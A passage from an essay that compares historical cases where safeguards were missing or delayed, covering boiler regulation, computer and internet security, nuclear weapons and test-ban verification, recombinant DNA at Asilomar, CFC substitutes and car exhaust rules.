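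The second steamboat law, passed in 1852, was much more exact. Inspectors now had to give each boiler a yearly hydrostatic test, filling it with water and pumping it up to one and a half times its working pressure. The working pressure itself could not exceed 110 pounds per square inch. Because water hardly compresses, a weak boiler leaks or cracks during the test instead of exploding as it would when full of steam. The law also required a safety valve in a locked case, an adequate supply of water and boiler plates stamped with their quality, and it let inspectors license engineers. Congress barred passenger steamboats from receiving their papers until they complied.

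Langlois and colleagues measured the results by comparing explosions on the western rivers with the distance passengers and crew travelled. The table gives simple averages of their yearly rates.

| Years | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1825–1838, before either law | 34 | 286 |
| 1839–1852, under the first law | 9 | 88 |
| 1853–1860, under the second law | 2 | 28 |

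Langlois and colleagues found no measurable effect from the first law. Explosions had been growing rarer for years, and the improvement after 1838 continued that trend. After 1852 the rate fell well below the trend, averaging a little over a third of the predicted level from 1853 to 1860.

Better machinery, which reached the rivers at about the same time, may account for some of that drop. The most important improvement was probably the "doctor pump". Older pumps fed water to the boilers using power from the main drive shaft, so they stopped whenever the boat did. Crews kept the fires going at the landing to save time, the water level fell, and the exposed metal overheated and weakened. This is why most explosions happened at or near docks. A captain could have let the steam down at every stop, as the 1838 act required, but then he had to raise it again before leaving, and many would not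 accept the delay. The doctor pump kept the water flowing while the boat stood still, so captains could protect the boilers without that delay.

The statistics still suggest that the law deserves a good deal of credit. Langlois and colleagues found no significant break in the trend when they tested the earlier dates of 1848 and 1850. However, they had only 36 yearly figures, and the paper is a first draft.

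#### Missing knowledge or missing enforcement?

If the hydrostatic tests of 1852 did much to make boilers safer, the steam engine is a less clear example of missing science delaying a safeguard than it first appears. The test requires no correct theory of explosions, only someone willing to pressurize the boiler and condemn it if it fails.

People had proposed safeguards for steamboat boilers long before Congress required them. In 1817 a parliamentary committee in London recommended that steamboat owners use boilers made of wrought iron instead of cast iron, have them inspected and tested, and fit each with two safety valves set to a third of the test pressure. In the same year a panel appointed by the Philadelphia city council proposed two safety valves, one of them locked, and tests like those that gunmakers used on barrels. Parliament did not act on its committee's recommendations, and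 the Pennsylvania legislature ignored the panel's. Congress adopted much of the Philadelphia proposal in 1852.

In 1817 those safeguards were unproven as well as unused, because nobody had evidence that they would prevent many explosions. Ignorance also made it harder to pass a law. *Gently Down the Stream* (2002) lists disagreement about the causes of explosions among the obstacles Congress faced, along with opposition from steamboat owners and doubts about whether the Constitution allowed such a law. The Franklin Institute's report largely removed the excuse of ignorance in 1836, and the delay from then until 1852 was mostly political. In the last eight months of that delay, seven explosions killed more than 700 people, according to *Steamboat Act of 1852*.

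The 1852 act did not cover locomotives or factory boilers, and it did not stop people from taking risks on the rivers. In 1865 the Sultana, with a legal capacity of 376 passengers, headed up the Mississippi carrying more than 2,000 people, most of them released prisoners of war. Workmen had just replaced a bulging section of its boiler with a thinner plate, in about thirty hours. The people in charge did not need new science to recognize these dangers. The boiler exploded, and probably more than 1,500 people died.

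Britain was slow to regulate as well. The Manchester Steam Users' Association, founded in 1854, sent engineers to inspect its members' boilers, but membership was voluntary, and explosions killed 617 people between 1864 and 1874. Bartrip's *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* quotes a contemporary who found it hard to understand why factory boilers in the charge of inexperienced people went "without any inspection whatever". The *Boiler Explosions Act, 1882* (Irish Statute Book) required owners or users to report an explosion to the Board of Trade within 24 hours, so officials could at least learn from each one.

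British standards tightened towards the end of the nineteenth century, and in 1905 boiler explosions killed only 14 people in Britain, compared with 383 in the United States. The United States had about twice as many people, and probably more boilers per person, but that can hardly account for a 27-fold difference. Both countries had access to the same science, so most of the American deaths that year appear to have resulted from a failure to use safeguards that already existed.

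In March 1905 an old boiler exploded in the Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. An inspector had examined it the previous December. The investigation blamed a hidden defect, and inspectors of the time had little more than their eyes to find one. Thomson dates gamma-ray pictures of metal castings and welds to the 1930s, and dyes that reveal surface cracks to the 1940s. Massachusetts adopted strict boiler rules in 1908, and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers issued a national code in 1914, which most states later wrote into law. By about 1970 American boilers rarely exploded, although they worked at far higher pressures than those Watt had feared.

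#### Leveson's comparison with software

Leveson wrote her history as a warning to people putting computers in charge of dangerous machines. She thought software engineering lagged behind computer hardware as the boiler had lagged behind the engine. Programmers were inventing tools faster than anyone tested them, and some of their safety devices rested on guesses about what causes errors.

The best example in Nancy Leveson's "High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software" is N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the computer runs every version and uses the majority answer. Engineers borrowed the idea from hardware, where it protects against parts that break at random. Software fails because someone made a mistake, and different programmers may make the same mistake in the same difficult place. Most computerised commercial aircraft used the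 method, yet the early studies had not checked whether the versions failed independently, and later experiments cast doubt on whether they did. Steam boilers had similarly relied on safety plugs made of fusible alloy before Bache tested the alloy.

She recommended keeping safety-critical software simple enough to check. A Canadian nuclear plant ran its emergency shutdown on about 6,000 lines of simple code, which engineers could verify by several methods. The equivalent system proposed for the British reactor Sizewell B had 100,000 lines, which she considered too many to verify with the techniques of the day. Keeping software simple lets engineers verify it without waiting for better techniques, but they have to give up whatever functions the extra code would have provided.

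She also preferred promoting safety devices to opposing the technology, as Watt had. Her model was the electrical engineer Elihu Thomson, who thought high-voltage current was too dangerous as it stood but promoted safety devices for it while Thomas Edison campaigned against it. This advice is sensible when someone knows how to build the devices. Nobody knew how to build them reliably for early boilers, and a slower spread of high-pressure steam might have saved lives while people learned.

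### Shared and networked computers

The software in Leveson's examples fails by accident. When many people share a computer, some of them may also try to make it fail.

In the 1960s engineers developed time-sharing, which let many people use one computer at once from separate terminals. The US military wanted to share machines that held secret files, and it asked a task force under Willis Ware, a computer engineer at RAND, whether this was safe. The group reported in February 1970 that existing technology could provide acceptable security in a closed setting, where every user had a security clearance and guards protected the terminals and the lines, but not in an open setting, where uncleared users worked at unprotected terminals.

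The main difficulty was the operating system, the program that divides the machine among its users and is supposed to keep them out of each other's files. Operating systems were already so large that nobody could show that one was free of errors, and a hostile user needed to find only a single error. The experts said in advance that this safeguard was missing, and their customer wanted it and could pay for it.

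A 1972 study for the US Air Force, led by the consultant James Anderson, explained that teams hired to break into commercial systems usually succeeded, and that repairing the faults they found gave no assurance about the faults they had missed. Anderson's panel proposed building security around a reference monitor, a component that would check every attempt to read or change data. It had to be impossible to bypass, protected from tampering and small enough for people to analyse completely. The proposal turned Ware's general finding into a specification. Meeting it took much longer, and the full machine-checked proof of the seL4 operating-system core came 37 years later.

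In the meantime, the military could protect secrets by giving each level of secrecy its own computer, or by letting one group use a machine at a time and clearing it between groups. These safeguards worked, but computers were very expensive, and the military lost much of the benefit of sharing them.

#### Could the internet's designers have made it secure?

While Anderson's successors worked on single machines, other engineers were connecting machines. Vint Cerf and Robert Kahn published the design that became the internet's basic protocols in 1974, and the ARPANET, the internet's military-funded predecessor, switched to them at the start of 1983. The protocols did not encrypt messages or verify who had sent them.

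Cerf has since said he would have liked much stronger authentication and encryption, but the technology was not available to him. The dates largely support this. With the encryption of 1974, two computers had to share a secret key before they could communicate privately. A network of 1,000 computers has 499,500 possible pairs, and someone would have had to deliver a key to each pair in secret or run a central office that every user trusted. Public-key cryptography removes most of this difficulty, because each computer can publish one key for others to use and keep a matching one secret. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea in 1976, and Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman published a practical method in 1978. Even then, the arithmetic was slow on ordinary computers.

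Other facts fit this explanation less well. Cerf also worked with the National Security Agency in the 1970s on a secured version of the network, using classified technology that he could not share with his colleagues. So some protection was feasible for a limited group of users, but secrecy rules kept it from the rest. In 1988 David Clark, one of the internet's chief engineers, set out eight goals behind its design, and security was not among them. The first was to connect existing networks. The other seven, in order of importance, ranged from surviving the loss of equipment to keeping account of who used what.

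Users neglected even easy measures that required no new mathematics, such as choosing better passwords. In December 1973 the engineer Robert Metcalfe warned ARPANET users that many sites had easily guessed passwords, and that two high-school students had already obtained one that gave control of a system.

The worm that Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student, released on 2 November 1988 allows a fairly direct test of the designers' claim. It copied itself from computer to computer and soon overloaded many of them. The usual estimate is that it reached about 6,000 machines, a tenth of the internet, though this was little more than a guess. It got in through a debugging feature left active in a mail program, and through another program that accepted more text than it had room for, so that the excess overwrote part of its memory. Anderson's panel had described a very similar flaw in 1972.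 The worm also guessed passwords and exploited arrangements by which one computer accepted users from another without a password.

Encrypting network traffic would have done almost nothing to stop the 1988 Morris worm. Programmers closed the holes it used within days, and careful administrators could have closed some of them earlier, so those safeguards were available but unused. But no one in 1970 or 1988 had a way to find every such hole in a large program before an attacker did, and no operating system in wide use today has been proven free of them.

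The designers' claim therefore holds up best for the network they wanted, one open to strangers, in the year they designed it, and it explains much less of what followed. The browser company Netscape introduced encryption for web pages in 1995, seventeen years after the practical public-key method. Until 2000, US export rules restricted strong encryption in products sold abroad. Most websites then used encryption only for passwords and payments, because the certificates cost money and the calculations slowed their servers. Free certificates became widely available at the end of 2015, and Firefox users did not load more than half of their pages over encrypted connections until early 2017. The safeguard was somewhat expensive when it first became available, but many sites still did not use it long after the expense had become small.

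### Nuclear weapons

People eventually built at least some of the safeguards that boilers and computers had lacked. There is still no reliable technical defence against nuclear weapons, although the physicist Leo Szilard foresaw the danger in 1933. He realised that if a neutron could make an atom release more than one further neutron, the reaction could multiply and give off an enormous amount of energy.

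Szilard patented the idea in Britain in 1934 and asked the authorities to keep the patent secret. In 2015 Katja Grace published a study of his efforts for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation that wanted to know whether he was a good example of someone acting early on a foreseen risk. According to MIRI's summary, *New report*, she found it unclear whether Szilard meant the patent to hide the idea or to interest the military in it, but it achieved neither.

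The historian Alex Wellerstein favours the second explanation. In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, he told Grace that a secret military patent was a way to force security officials and technical experts to examine the idea. Szilard hoped they would then pay for research, but they did not, and Wellerstein thinks they had good reasons.

Szilard had foreseen the danger only in outline. Nobody discovered nuclear fission, the splitting of heavy atoms such as uranium, until the end of 1938. Szilard imagined a much milder process and planned to search for it by firing neutrons at one element after another, starting far from uranium. His patent contained several errors, and no experiment supported it. An official who read it in 1934 could not have distinguished it from the work of a crank. Eleven years passed between the patent and the first bomb, but the warning was credible for only about the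 last six.

Once physicists announced fission, Szilard understood its importance sooner than almost anyone, because he had been thinking about the problem for five years. He found by experiment that fission releases extra neutrons. Fearing that Germany would build a bomb, he cabled other physicists and asked them not to publish fission research. Scientists in the United States, Britain and Denmark agreed, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie in France refused. He published a measurement of 3.5 neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5) and remarked that a chain reaction seemed possible. According to MIRI, his paper led several countries to start nuclear weapons programmes.

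Even if Joliot-Curie had agreed to stay silent, the attempt might not have achieved much. The discovery of fission was already public, and any well-equipped laboratory could count the neutrons, so silence would probably have delayed the news by months. Silence could only gain time, and nobody was developing a safeguard that could have been finished in that time.

Szilard's other famous step was the letter that Albert Einstein sent to President Roosevelt in 1939, which led to a small advisory committee on uranium. Both Grace and Wellerstein doubt that the letter had much influence on the bomb. By 1941 the Americans had concluded that a bomb was probably too difficult to justify the effort, but a British study that found it feasible changed their minds. Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research, then took control of the work and pushed it into production.

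Grace concluded that Szilard made several correct and important predictions, and that his efforts probably slowed the German project in expectation. This may have made little difference, because the Germans were far behind for unrelated reasons. MIRI says nobody had separately vetted these conclusions. Wellerstein considers the secrecy campaign the most important thing Szilard did, because it accustomed physicists to having their papers reviewed for security, and the wartime bomb project took over that review system.

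Szilard wanted the Allies to have nuclear weapons before Germany did, and he helped build the first reactor. After Germany's defeat, he petitioned against using the bomb on Japan. In August 1945 the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan, killing well over 100,000 people.

The American government could have prevented the deaths from the atomic bombs by not dropping them, so technological immaturity explains only why nobody in Hiroshima could prevent the deaths. When an attacker intends the harm, the sorting test must depend on what the defenders could have done if all of them had wanted to prevent it. Japan might have shot down the aircraft, but nobody could make a city withstand the explosion. Long-range missiles later made interception much harder. Several countries have since built interceptors, but none has shown that it could stop a large attack, so the safeguard is still unproven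 at best.

Some of the people who built the atomic bomb saw at once that it could lead to an arms race. In September 1945 Vannevar Bush wrote to President Truman that the choice was between a secret arms race and international collaboration. He thought the United States could not keep its scientific knowledge secret without changing much of its way of life. Placing the bomb under international control was a popular idea for a time, even among military men, until relations with the Soviet Union deteriorated. Governments that still wanted limits had to rely on narrower agreements, and at first they lacked the means to detect cheating on a ban on all nuclear tests.

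## Historical cases in which people waited, settled for less or forced the safeguard

In 1963 the nuclear powers agreed to ban only the tests they were confident of detecting. Other groups that lacked a safeguard either waited for one or required others to develop it. Biologists put off some experiments in the 1970s until there were safer ways to do them, and governments used the law to make manufacturers clean up car exhausts and replace chemicals that destroy ozone.

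### Waiting: recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA, the molecule that carries genes, and join pieces from different species. They usually put the result, called recombinant DNA, into the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, which copies it whenever it divides. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to do this with DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. But *E. coli* lives in the human gut, so colleagues worried that an escaped bacterium might carry cancer genes from person to person, and Berg postponed the experiment.

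In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment. The first would give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that they did not already have. The second would put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. Berg's group went further than Szilard, who had asked physicists only to stop publishing. Most researchers complied, although nobody had evidence that such an experiment had ever hurt anyone.

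About 150 people, nearly all of them life scientists, met in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide what to do next. They recommended keeping the most dangerous experiments on hold and allowing the rest with precautions matched to their estimated risk. Physical precautions, such as sealed cabinets and filtered air, would fail if somebody was careless, so the group also wanted bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory, which would make a spill harmless. No such strain existed, so this safeguard was missing in the strict sense.

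#### Making a bacterium that could not escape

Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama in Birmingham, took on the job. He started with K-12, a strain of *E. coli* that laboratories had grown since the 1920s, and disabled it one function at a time.

Curtiss mainly targeted the cell wall. *E. coli* needs diaminopimelic acid to build its wall, and the human body does not supply it. A mutant that cannot make the acid should burst as it grows, unless a scientist adds some to its food. But some mutants survived by surrounding themselves with a slime that held them together, so Curtiss also had to remove genes for making the slime. Further mutations left the strain sensitive to bile and ultraviolet light and unable to make an ingredient of its DNA.

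Bacteria can also undo a mutation by chance. The patent on these strains, *Modified microorganisms and method of preparing and using same*, recommends either deleting a stretch of DNA or disabling the same function in two places. The second method works because a cell is much less likely to reverse two mutations than one. If, for illustration, one cell in a million can reverse each mutation, and the reversals are independent, only one in a trillion will reverse both.

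Developing a safe strain took more than a year, much longer than some scientists at Asilomar had expected. Curtiss named it chi-1776, for the bicentennial of American independence. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most American biomedical research, issued rules based on the Asilomar recommendations. For some experiments, the rules required a strain in which no more than one cell in 100 million could maintain the foreign DNA under conditions that imitated nature. The NIH certified chi-1776 as meeting this standard the same year. Because some laboratories were near hospitals, Alexander, Alexander and Curtiss later tested whether the strain could survive in human blood serum. *Bactericidal activity of human serum against Escherichia coli chi1776* (1980) reported that serum from both healthy and sick people killed it readily.

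#### Why the biologists could wait

The biologists gave up little by waiting. Few laboratories could do the experiments in 1974, and no company yet sold anything made with the technique. Researchers lost some months of work on a few projects but could carry on with others. Many also depended on NIH funding, so they had a strong reason to obey the agency's rules once it issued them.

It also helped that they could specify exactly what they were waiting for. A laboratory could test whether the safeguard met the standard by putting a billion bacteria in a hostile environment and counting the survivors.

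*Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that the scientists' self-policing was a small part of a longer public process. On the evening the NIH announced its rules, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a hearing on whether Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology should do such research in the city. A board of local citizens then met twice a week through the autumn, and in February 1977 the city adopted an ordinance stricter than the federal rules, with regular laboratory inspections. Cambridge later became a centre of the biotechnology industry, so the rules evidently did not drive the research away.

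But the pause appealed only to the conscience of university scientists, and it did nothing to stop the Soviet Union, which in the same years was secretly expanding a biological weapons programme that used genetic engineering.

#### How the risk looks now

Ordinary laboratory work turned out to be much less dangerous than the biologists had feared. In 1977 infectious disease specialists concluded that adding DNA to K-12 was unlikely to turn it into an epidemic germ, because it had lost too many of the traits that a germ needs. Researchers also got reassuring results when they fed mice bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse tumour virus. The NIH began relaxing its rules at the end of the decade, and most work with K-12 is now exempt from them, according to a University of Utah fact sheet. Scientists gladly gave up chi-1776, which grew slowly and needed a special diet. Decades of experiments with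 ordinary K-12 have caused no known outbreak.

Ordinary E. coli K-12 was probably safe enough all along for most of what researchers wanted to do, so Asilomar is not a case of people averting a disaster by waiting. But nobody could have known that in 1974, and pausing to find out was reasonable. The case also shows that people can specify, build and test a missing safeguard in about two and a half years when the problem is narrow and they have agreed to wait.

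### Settling for less: the nuclear test ban

The campaign to ban nuclear tests began with concern about fallout. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test contaminated a Japanese fishing boat, killing one man and making several others seriously ill. In *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, a history of the effort to police a comprehensive test ban treaty, Richards and Zavales (1996) report that the American, Soviet and British leaders all apparently favoured banning every test. But the United States wanted a way to detect cheating before it signed a treaty, while the Soviet Union wanted the ban first.

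In July and August 1958 experts from both sides met in Geneva to work out what instruments could detect. They agreed that sound waves, radio signals and radioactive debris would reveal explosions in the air, and that sound would reveal explosions in the sea. A bomb buried deep enough releases no debris. Distant instruments can detect it only by its seismic waves, the vibrations that earthquakes also produce.

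The experts had data from only one such explosion, an American test called Rainier in September 1957. Its yield was 1.7 kilotons, the energy of 1,700 tons of TNT. About ten earthquakes a day worldwide produce waves of similar size.

The only accepted way to tell an explosion from an earthquake was by the direction in which the ground first moved. An explosion pushes outwards on all sides, so the ground should first move up at every distant station. In an earthquake, blocks of rock slide past each other, so the ground should first move down at some stations. To use this method, a network had to record the very beginning of a faint signal clearly at several stations.

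The Soviet experts thought 100 to 110 stations would be enough. Two American physicists calculated that it would take about 650 to identify 90% of events as large as a one-kiloton explosion. Both sides eventually accepted a British compromise of 160 to 170 land stations and ten ships. This network would identify 90% of events equivalent to five kilotons or more. Inspectors would have to visit the sites of the rest, which the experts estimated at 20 to 100 a year.

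#### How the agreement came apart

The agreement lasted less than five months. In October 1958 the United States carried out more underground tests, and in January its negotiators announced that small explosions were harder to identify than the experts had believed. The Geneva network would reliably identify only explosions of about 20 kilotons or more, larger than the Hiroshima bomb. Carl Romney, a seismologist with the US Air Force, told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would look the same as five-kiloton explosions. By the early 1970s seismologists knew that the true number was close to zero.

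Then Albert Latter, a physicist at RAND, found a way to cheat on a nuclear test ban. He calculated that setting off a bomb in a large enough underground cavity could make the seismic signal up to 300 times weaker, so a 300-kiloton explosion might look like one kiloton. Later experiments supported the principle but found a smaller reduction, and the method proved hard to carry out. In 1962 American engineers planned to dig a cavity for a test of just 0.1 kilotons, at a cost of $3.2 million. A cheat would have to dig a far larger one in secret, and by 1965 the engineers had spent more than the planned amount without starting theirs.

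The experts met again in late 1959 and quarrelled over the new data. Barth, in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, describes how they fitted two different formulas to the same series of tests. With M for the seismic magnitude, Y for the yield in kilotons and logarithms to base 10, these were

M = 3.65 + log Y (American)

M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y (Soviet).

The formulas give nearly the same magnitude for a 20-kiloton explosion, 4.95 and 5.07, but differ more for a one-kiloton explosion, 3.65 and 4.2. Because small earthquakes are much more common than large ones, this difference greatly changes how many earthquakes would be at least as strong as a one-kiloton explosion. There would be about 25,000 a year on the American figures and only 3,000 on the final Soviet figures.

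Barth found that every scientist's position matched his nationality, even though the American delegation included both Latter, who opposed a test ban, and Hans Bethe, who supported one. He found no sign that either side was insincere, and there were so few data that an honest scientist could defend either reading of them. The US State Department's 1959 *Report of the Panel on Seismic Improvement* acknowledges that its estimates had all the limitations of such a small sample.

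#### The partial ban of 1963

For the next three years the two sides bargained over how many inspections the Americans could make on Soviet territory. The United States first asked for about twenty a year, was ready to accept eight to ten by the end of 1962, and came down to seven early in 1963. Khrushchev offered two or three, because he thought the inspectors would be spies. In August 1963 the two countries and Britain gave up on banning underground tests and signed a treaty that banned only those in the air, in space and under water. It had no provisions for verification, since each country could watch for those tests with its own instruments.

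The treaty greatly reduced fallout, but it hardly slowed the arms race. Over the next three decades, countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, about one a week. American military leaders had made a large underground programme a condition of their support. By settling for less, the negotiators solved the fallout problem, for which they had a safeguard, but negotiations on the other problem largely stopped for a generation.

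Meanwhile the science improved quickly. The American government had raised its spending on seismology more than thirtyfold and set up about 125 standard stations around the world. In the early 1960s seismologists noticed that explosions make much weaker surface waves than earthquakes when both send equally strong waves through the deep Earth. The difference averages about sixfold and is far easier to measure than the direction of a faint first movement. Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s monitoring was as good as the United States had wanted in 1963, and add that the Geneva network, which nobody built, would have been about ten times better.

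The partial ban contributed to this progress because the underground tests it allowed gave seismologists hundreds of explosions to practise on.

#### Seismology or politics?

Some seismologists came to believe that verification had never been the real obstacle to a test ban. In *Politics, technology, and the test ban*, Evernden (1985) argues that the obstacle had always been political and that governments had used verification as an excuse.

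This is convincing for the years after about 1970. In 1973, after two years of hearings with scientific experts, a senator said in the Congressional Record that the technical case for insisting on inspections was extremely weak. Sykes and Evernden (1982) argued in *The Verification of a Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban* that a seismic network could verify compliance with a total ban even if a country took extreme measures to hide small explosions. Both were defending methods from their own field, but later evidence supports them.

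This argument is less convincing for the years before 1963. The experts of 1958 were extrapolating from a single explosion, the first method they relied on proved unreliable, and the better method came too late to affect the talks. The Geneva network was an unproven safeguard, and a government that distrusted its rival had some reason to doubt it. But politics made the problem worse. The final gap between seven inspections and three had little to do with seismology, and Kennedy also doubted that the US Senate would accept a full ban.

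Seismologists can estimate the smallest explosion a network will detect, but part of the dispute was over whether that limit is low enough. That is not a technical question, because it depends on how much a country could gain from a secret test below the limit and how much risk its rivals will accept.

#### The comprehensive treaty

In September 1996 the United Nations adopted a treaty that bans all nuclear explosions. Its monitoring system has 170 seismic stations, by coincidence about as many as the experts proposed in 1958. It also has instruments that detect sound in the air and oceans, and radioactive particles in the air. More than 90% of the planned 337 facilities are working, according to *Что такое ДВЗЯИ*, a guide to the treaty by the Russian newspaper Kommersant. In 2006, when the system was much less complete, it detected North Korea's first test, which probably had a yield of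 less than a kiloton.

Thirty years later the treaty is still not in force. It requires ratification by 44 named countries, and nine of those ratifications are missing, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). The United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed but not ratified it. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Until the treaty takes effect, nobody can demand the on-site inspections it provides for.

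The US Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1999, after opponents argued that it could not be verified. *False and Misleading Claims About Verification During the Senate Debate* (Sykes, 2000) notes that opponents had made this argument for 45 years. In late 2025 the United States and Russia threatened to resume testing, but countries have carried out fewer than 12 tests in the past three decades, compared with more than 2,000 since 1945. Verification is now among the smaller obstacles to a full ban.

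### Forcing: chemicals that destroy ozone

A government that doesn't want to wait or settle for less can try technology forcing, which means setting a legal standard that current technology cannot meet, so that industry has to develop the means. The test-ban negotiators could not do this because no company stood to lose its business if seismology failed to improve, whereas refrigerant makers stood to lose theirs if they could not meet such a standard.

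Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap and non-toxic, and manufacturers put them in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs were drifting into the stratosphere and releasing chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. The reaction does not use up the chlorine, so one atom can destroy a great many ozone molecules.

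DuPont made about half of America's CFCs. It promised to stop if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment, and it began looking for substitutes. By the late 1970s its chemists had identified several, but all were too toxic or too expensive. Replacing CFCs in spray cans was easier because other propellants were available, and the United States ended most of that use in 1978.

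Then DuPont halted the research. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), a study that drew on the company's help, reports DuPont's explanation that no customer would pay more for a substitute while CFCs were still on sale. *Du Pont*, a hostile account by campaigners, says the company stopped because it knew that the new Reagan administration would not press it. The two explanations are compatible, since customers had no reason to pay more unless the government restricted CFCs, which seemed unlikely at the time. New scientific estimates had also cut the expected loss of ozone to between 2 and 4%.

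In 1985 British scientists reported a large hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, which nobody had predicted. Researchers did not yet know whether CFCs had caused it, but regulation suddenly looked likely. DuPont reviewed the science again and in September 1986 announced that it supported international limits. Industry now conceded that it could develop substitutes within about five years.

The Montreal Protocol, which 24 countries signed in September 1987, required them to halve CFC production by the end of the century. Stronger evidence against CFCs followed within months, and in 1990 the parties agreed to stop production by 2000. DuPont's researchers had filed 20 patents on new refrigerants by the end of 1989, according to the trade magazine ACHR News, and the company began selling them in 1991, about five years after it changed its position on CFCs.

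#### What the treaty changed

The substitutes remained expensive under the treaty. DuPont expected them to sell for five to ten times the price of the CFCs they replaced. But the refrigerant is a small part of the cost of a refrigerator. If a $500 refrigerator contains $2 worth of CFCs (invented figures), a tenfold increase adds $18 to the price, or less than 4%. Manufacturers could bear that cost, but none would volunteer to while a competitor could still buy CFCs. The substitutes had no market until governments restricted CFCs everywhere and every manufacturer needed a replacement.

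DuPont also expected to profit. CFCs had become a low-margin product that many firms could make, while the substitutes required difficult chemistry and hundreds of millions of dollars in new plants, which would keep most competitors out. The company said science alone had guided its decisions. Maxwell and Briscoe think its commercial interests mattered a good deal, and the timing supports their view, since DuPont turned towards substitutes in 1986, well before scientists had established what was causing the ozone hole.

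The treaty seems to have pushed companies to develop safeguards whose outline was already known. Chemists had identified candidate substitutes for CFCs, and some uses of CFCs could be replaced without new chemistry. Producers still had a lot of work to do. DuPont had spent more than $100 million on research by January 1990 and expected to spend up to $1 billion on plants and other costs, the Los Angeles Times (1990) reported. Customers also found some solutions that their suppliers had not planned for. Electronics firms, which had used CFCs to clean circuit boards, switched to water-based cleaning or changed their process so that the boards needed no cleaning.

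Some of the first substitutes still harmed the ozone layer slightly, and some of the next generation turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases. Even so, the Montreal Protocol has stopped 99% of world production of ozone-depleting chemicals, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018).

### Forcing: car exhausts

The US Clean Air Act of 1970 required new cars from the 1975 model year to emit 90% less carbon monoxide and unburnt fuel than 1970 models, with a similar cut in nitrogen oxides a year later. Congress based these limits on what it thought public health required, without first establishing that anyone could build such a car. General Motors said the goals were not technologically possible in the time allowed, and Lee Iacocca of Ford warned that the law could halt car production.

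The most promising device was the catalytic converter. It passes exhaust gas over a thin layer of hot platinum and palladium, where carbon monoxide and unburnt fuel react with oxygen to form carbon dioxide and water. The French engineer Eugene Houdry had built converters for vehicles in the 1950s, but the lead that oil companies added to petrol coated the metal and soon stopped the converters from working. No carmaker could solve that problem by itself. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) solved it by requiring large filling stations to sell unleaded petrol from July 1974.

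#### The court ruling of 1973

The act let carmakers ask for one extra year if they could show that the technology was not available. Several asked in 1972, and the head of the EPA, William Ruckelshaus, refused. They sued, and in February 1973 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled on *International Harvester v. Ruckelshaus*.

The law required a car to stay within the limits for 50,000 miles, and no test car had yet done so. The EPA had adjusted the results of tests that fell short of this and used them to predict that cars would pass. The court found that the agency had not shown its prediction to be reliable. It also thought that wrongly refusing a delay would be worse than wrongly granting one. A wrong refusal might leave a major company unable to sell cars, with serious effects on jobs and the economy, while a wrongly granted delay would make the air somewhat dirtier for a year.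 The court sent the decision back to the agency.

In effect, the judges were deciding what to do about an unproven safeguard. The converter worked in tests, but nobody could yet show that it would last.

Ruckelshaus then granted the extra year, but he set temporary limits for 1975 that were much tighter than the old ones, with the tightest in California. General Motors responded by fitting converters to nearly all of its 1975 cars, and most other new American cars had them too. Fuel economy improved that year, partly because engineers no longer had to make engines less efficient to clean up the exhaust.

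The carmakers had been partly right, since the original limits for unburnt fuel and carbon monoxide took effect only in 1980 and 1981, after further delays, and Congress relaxed the limit for nitrogen oxides. But they had been wrong to suggest that trying to meet the limits would shut down the industry. In tests in late 1972, a small Honda with a redesigned engine had met the 1975 limits without a converter.

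#### Immaturity as a result of weak incentives

When the carmakers said in 1970 that they had no device ready, they were telling the truth, but they were partly responsible for the lack of one. In 1964 they told California that they could not fit exhaust controls before the 1967 models. The state then approved four devices from independent manufacturers, which the carmakers would have had to install, and they found that they could fit their own to the 1966 models. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the major carmakers of conspiring since 1953 to hold back pollution controls. They settled without admitting anything, so no court decided whether the charge was true. Even without a conspiracy, a carmaker had little reason to spend money on cleaner exhausts, since the buyer would pay for the device while everyone else in the city got most of the benefit.

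DuPont's substitutes had stayed immature for a similar reason. No replacement for the main refrigerants was ready in 1985. But if the company's later estimate that development would take five years was about right, steady work from 1980 could have had one nearly ready by then.

The carmakers and DuPont therefore pass the sorting test only if we imagine their goodwill starting late. Much of the immaturity resulted from their choices not to develop the technology after the first credible warning. Outsiders often struggle to tell how much of it the companies could have avoided, because those that know most about what is possible would also have to pay for it. Setting a firm deadline is one way to find out.

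Even when a government requires a technology, it may not be ready in time. In 1990 California required that 2% of the cars large manufacturers sold in the state in 1998 produce no exhaust, which in practice meant battery cars. Carmakers built some, but the batteries remained heavy and expensive and gave a short range. In 1996 the state dropped the 1998 requirement.

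## What historical cases can and cannot show

It is better to compare historical cases than to rely on one, because a single case can support almost any lesson. For example, California's battery cars missed their deadline, while the catalytic converter nearly met its deadline.

| Case | Warning | What people lacked | Time until a safeguard worked | What they did meanwhile | What decided the outcome |
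|---|---|---|---|---|---|
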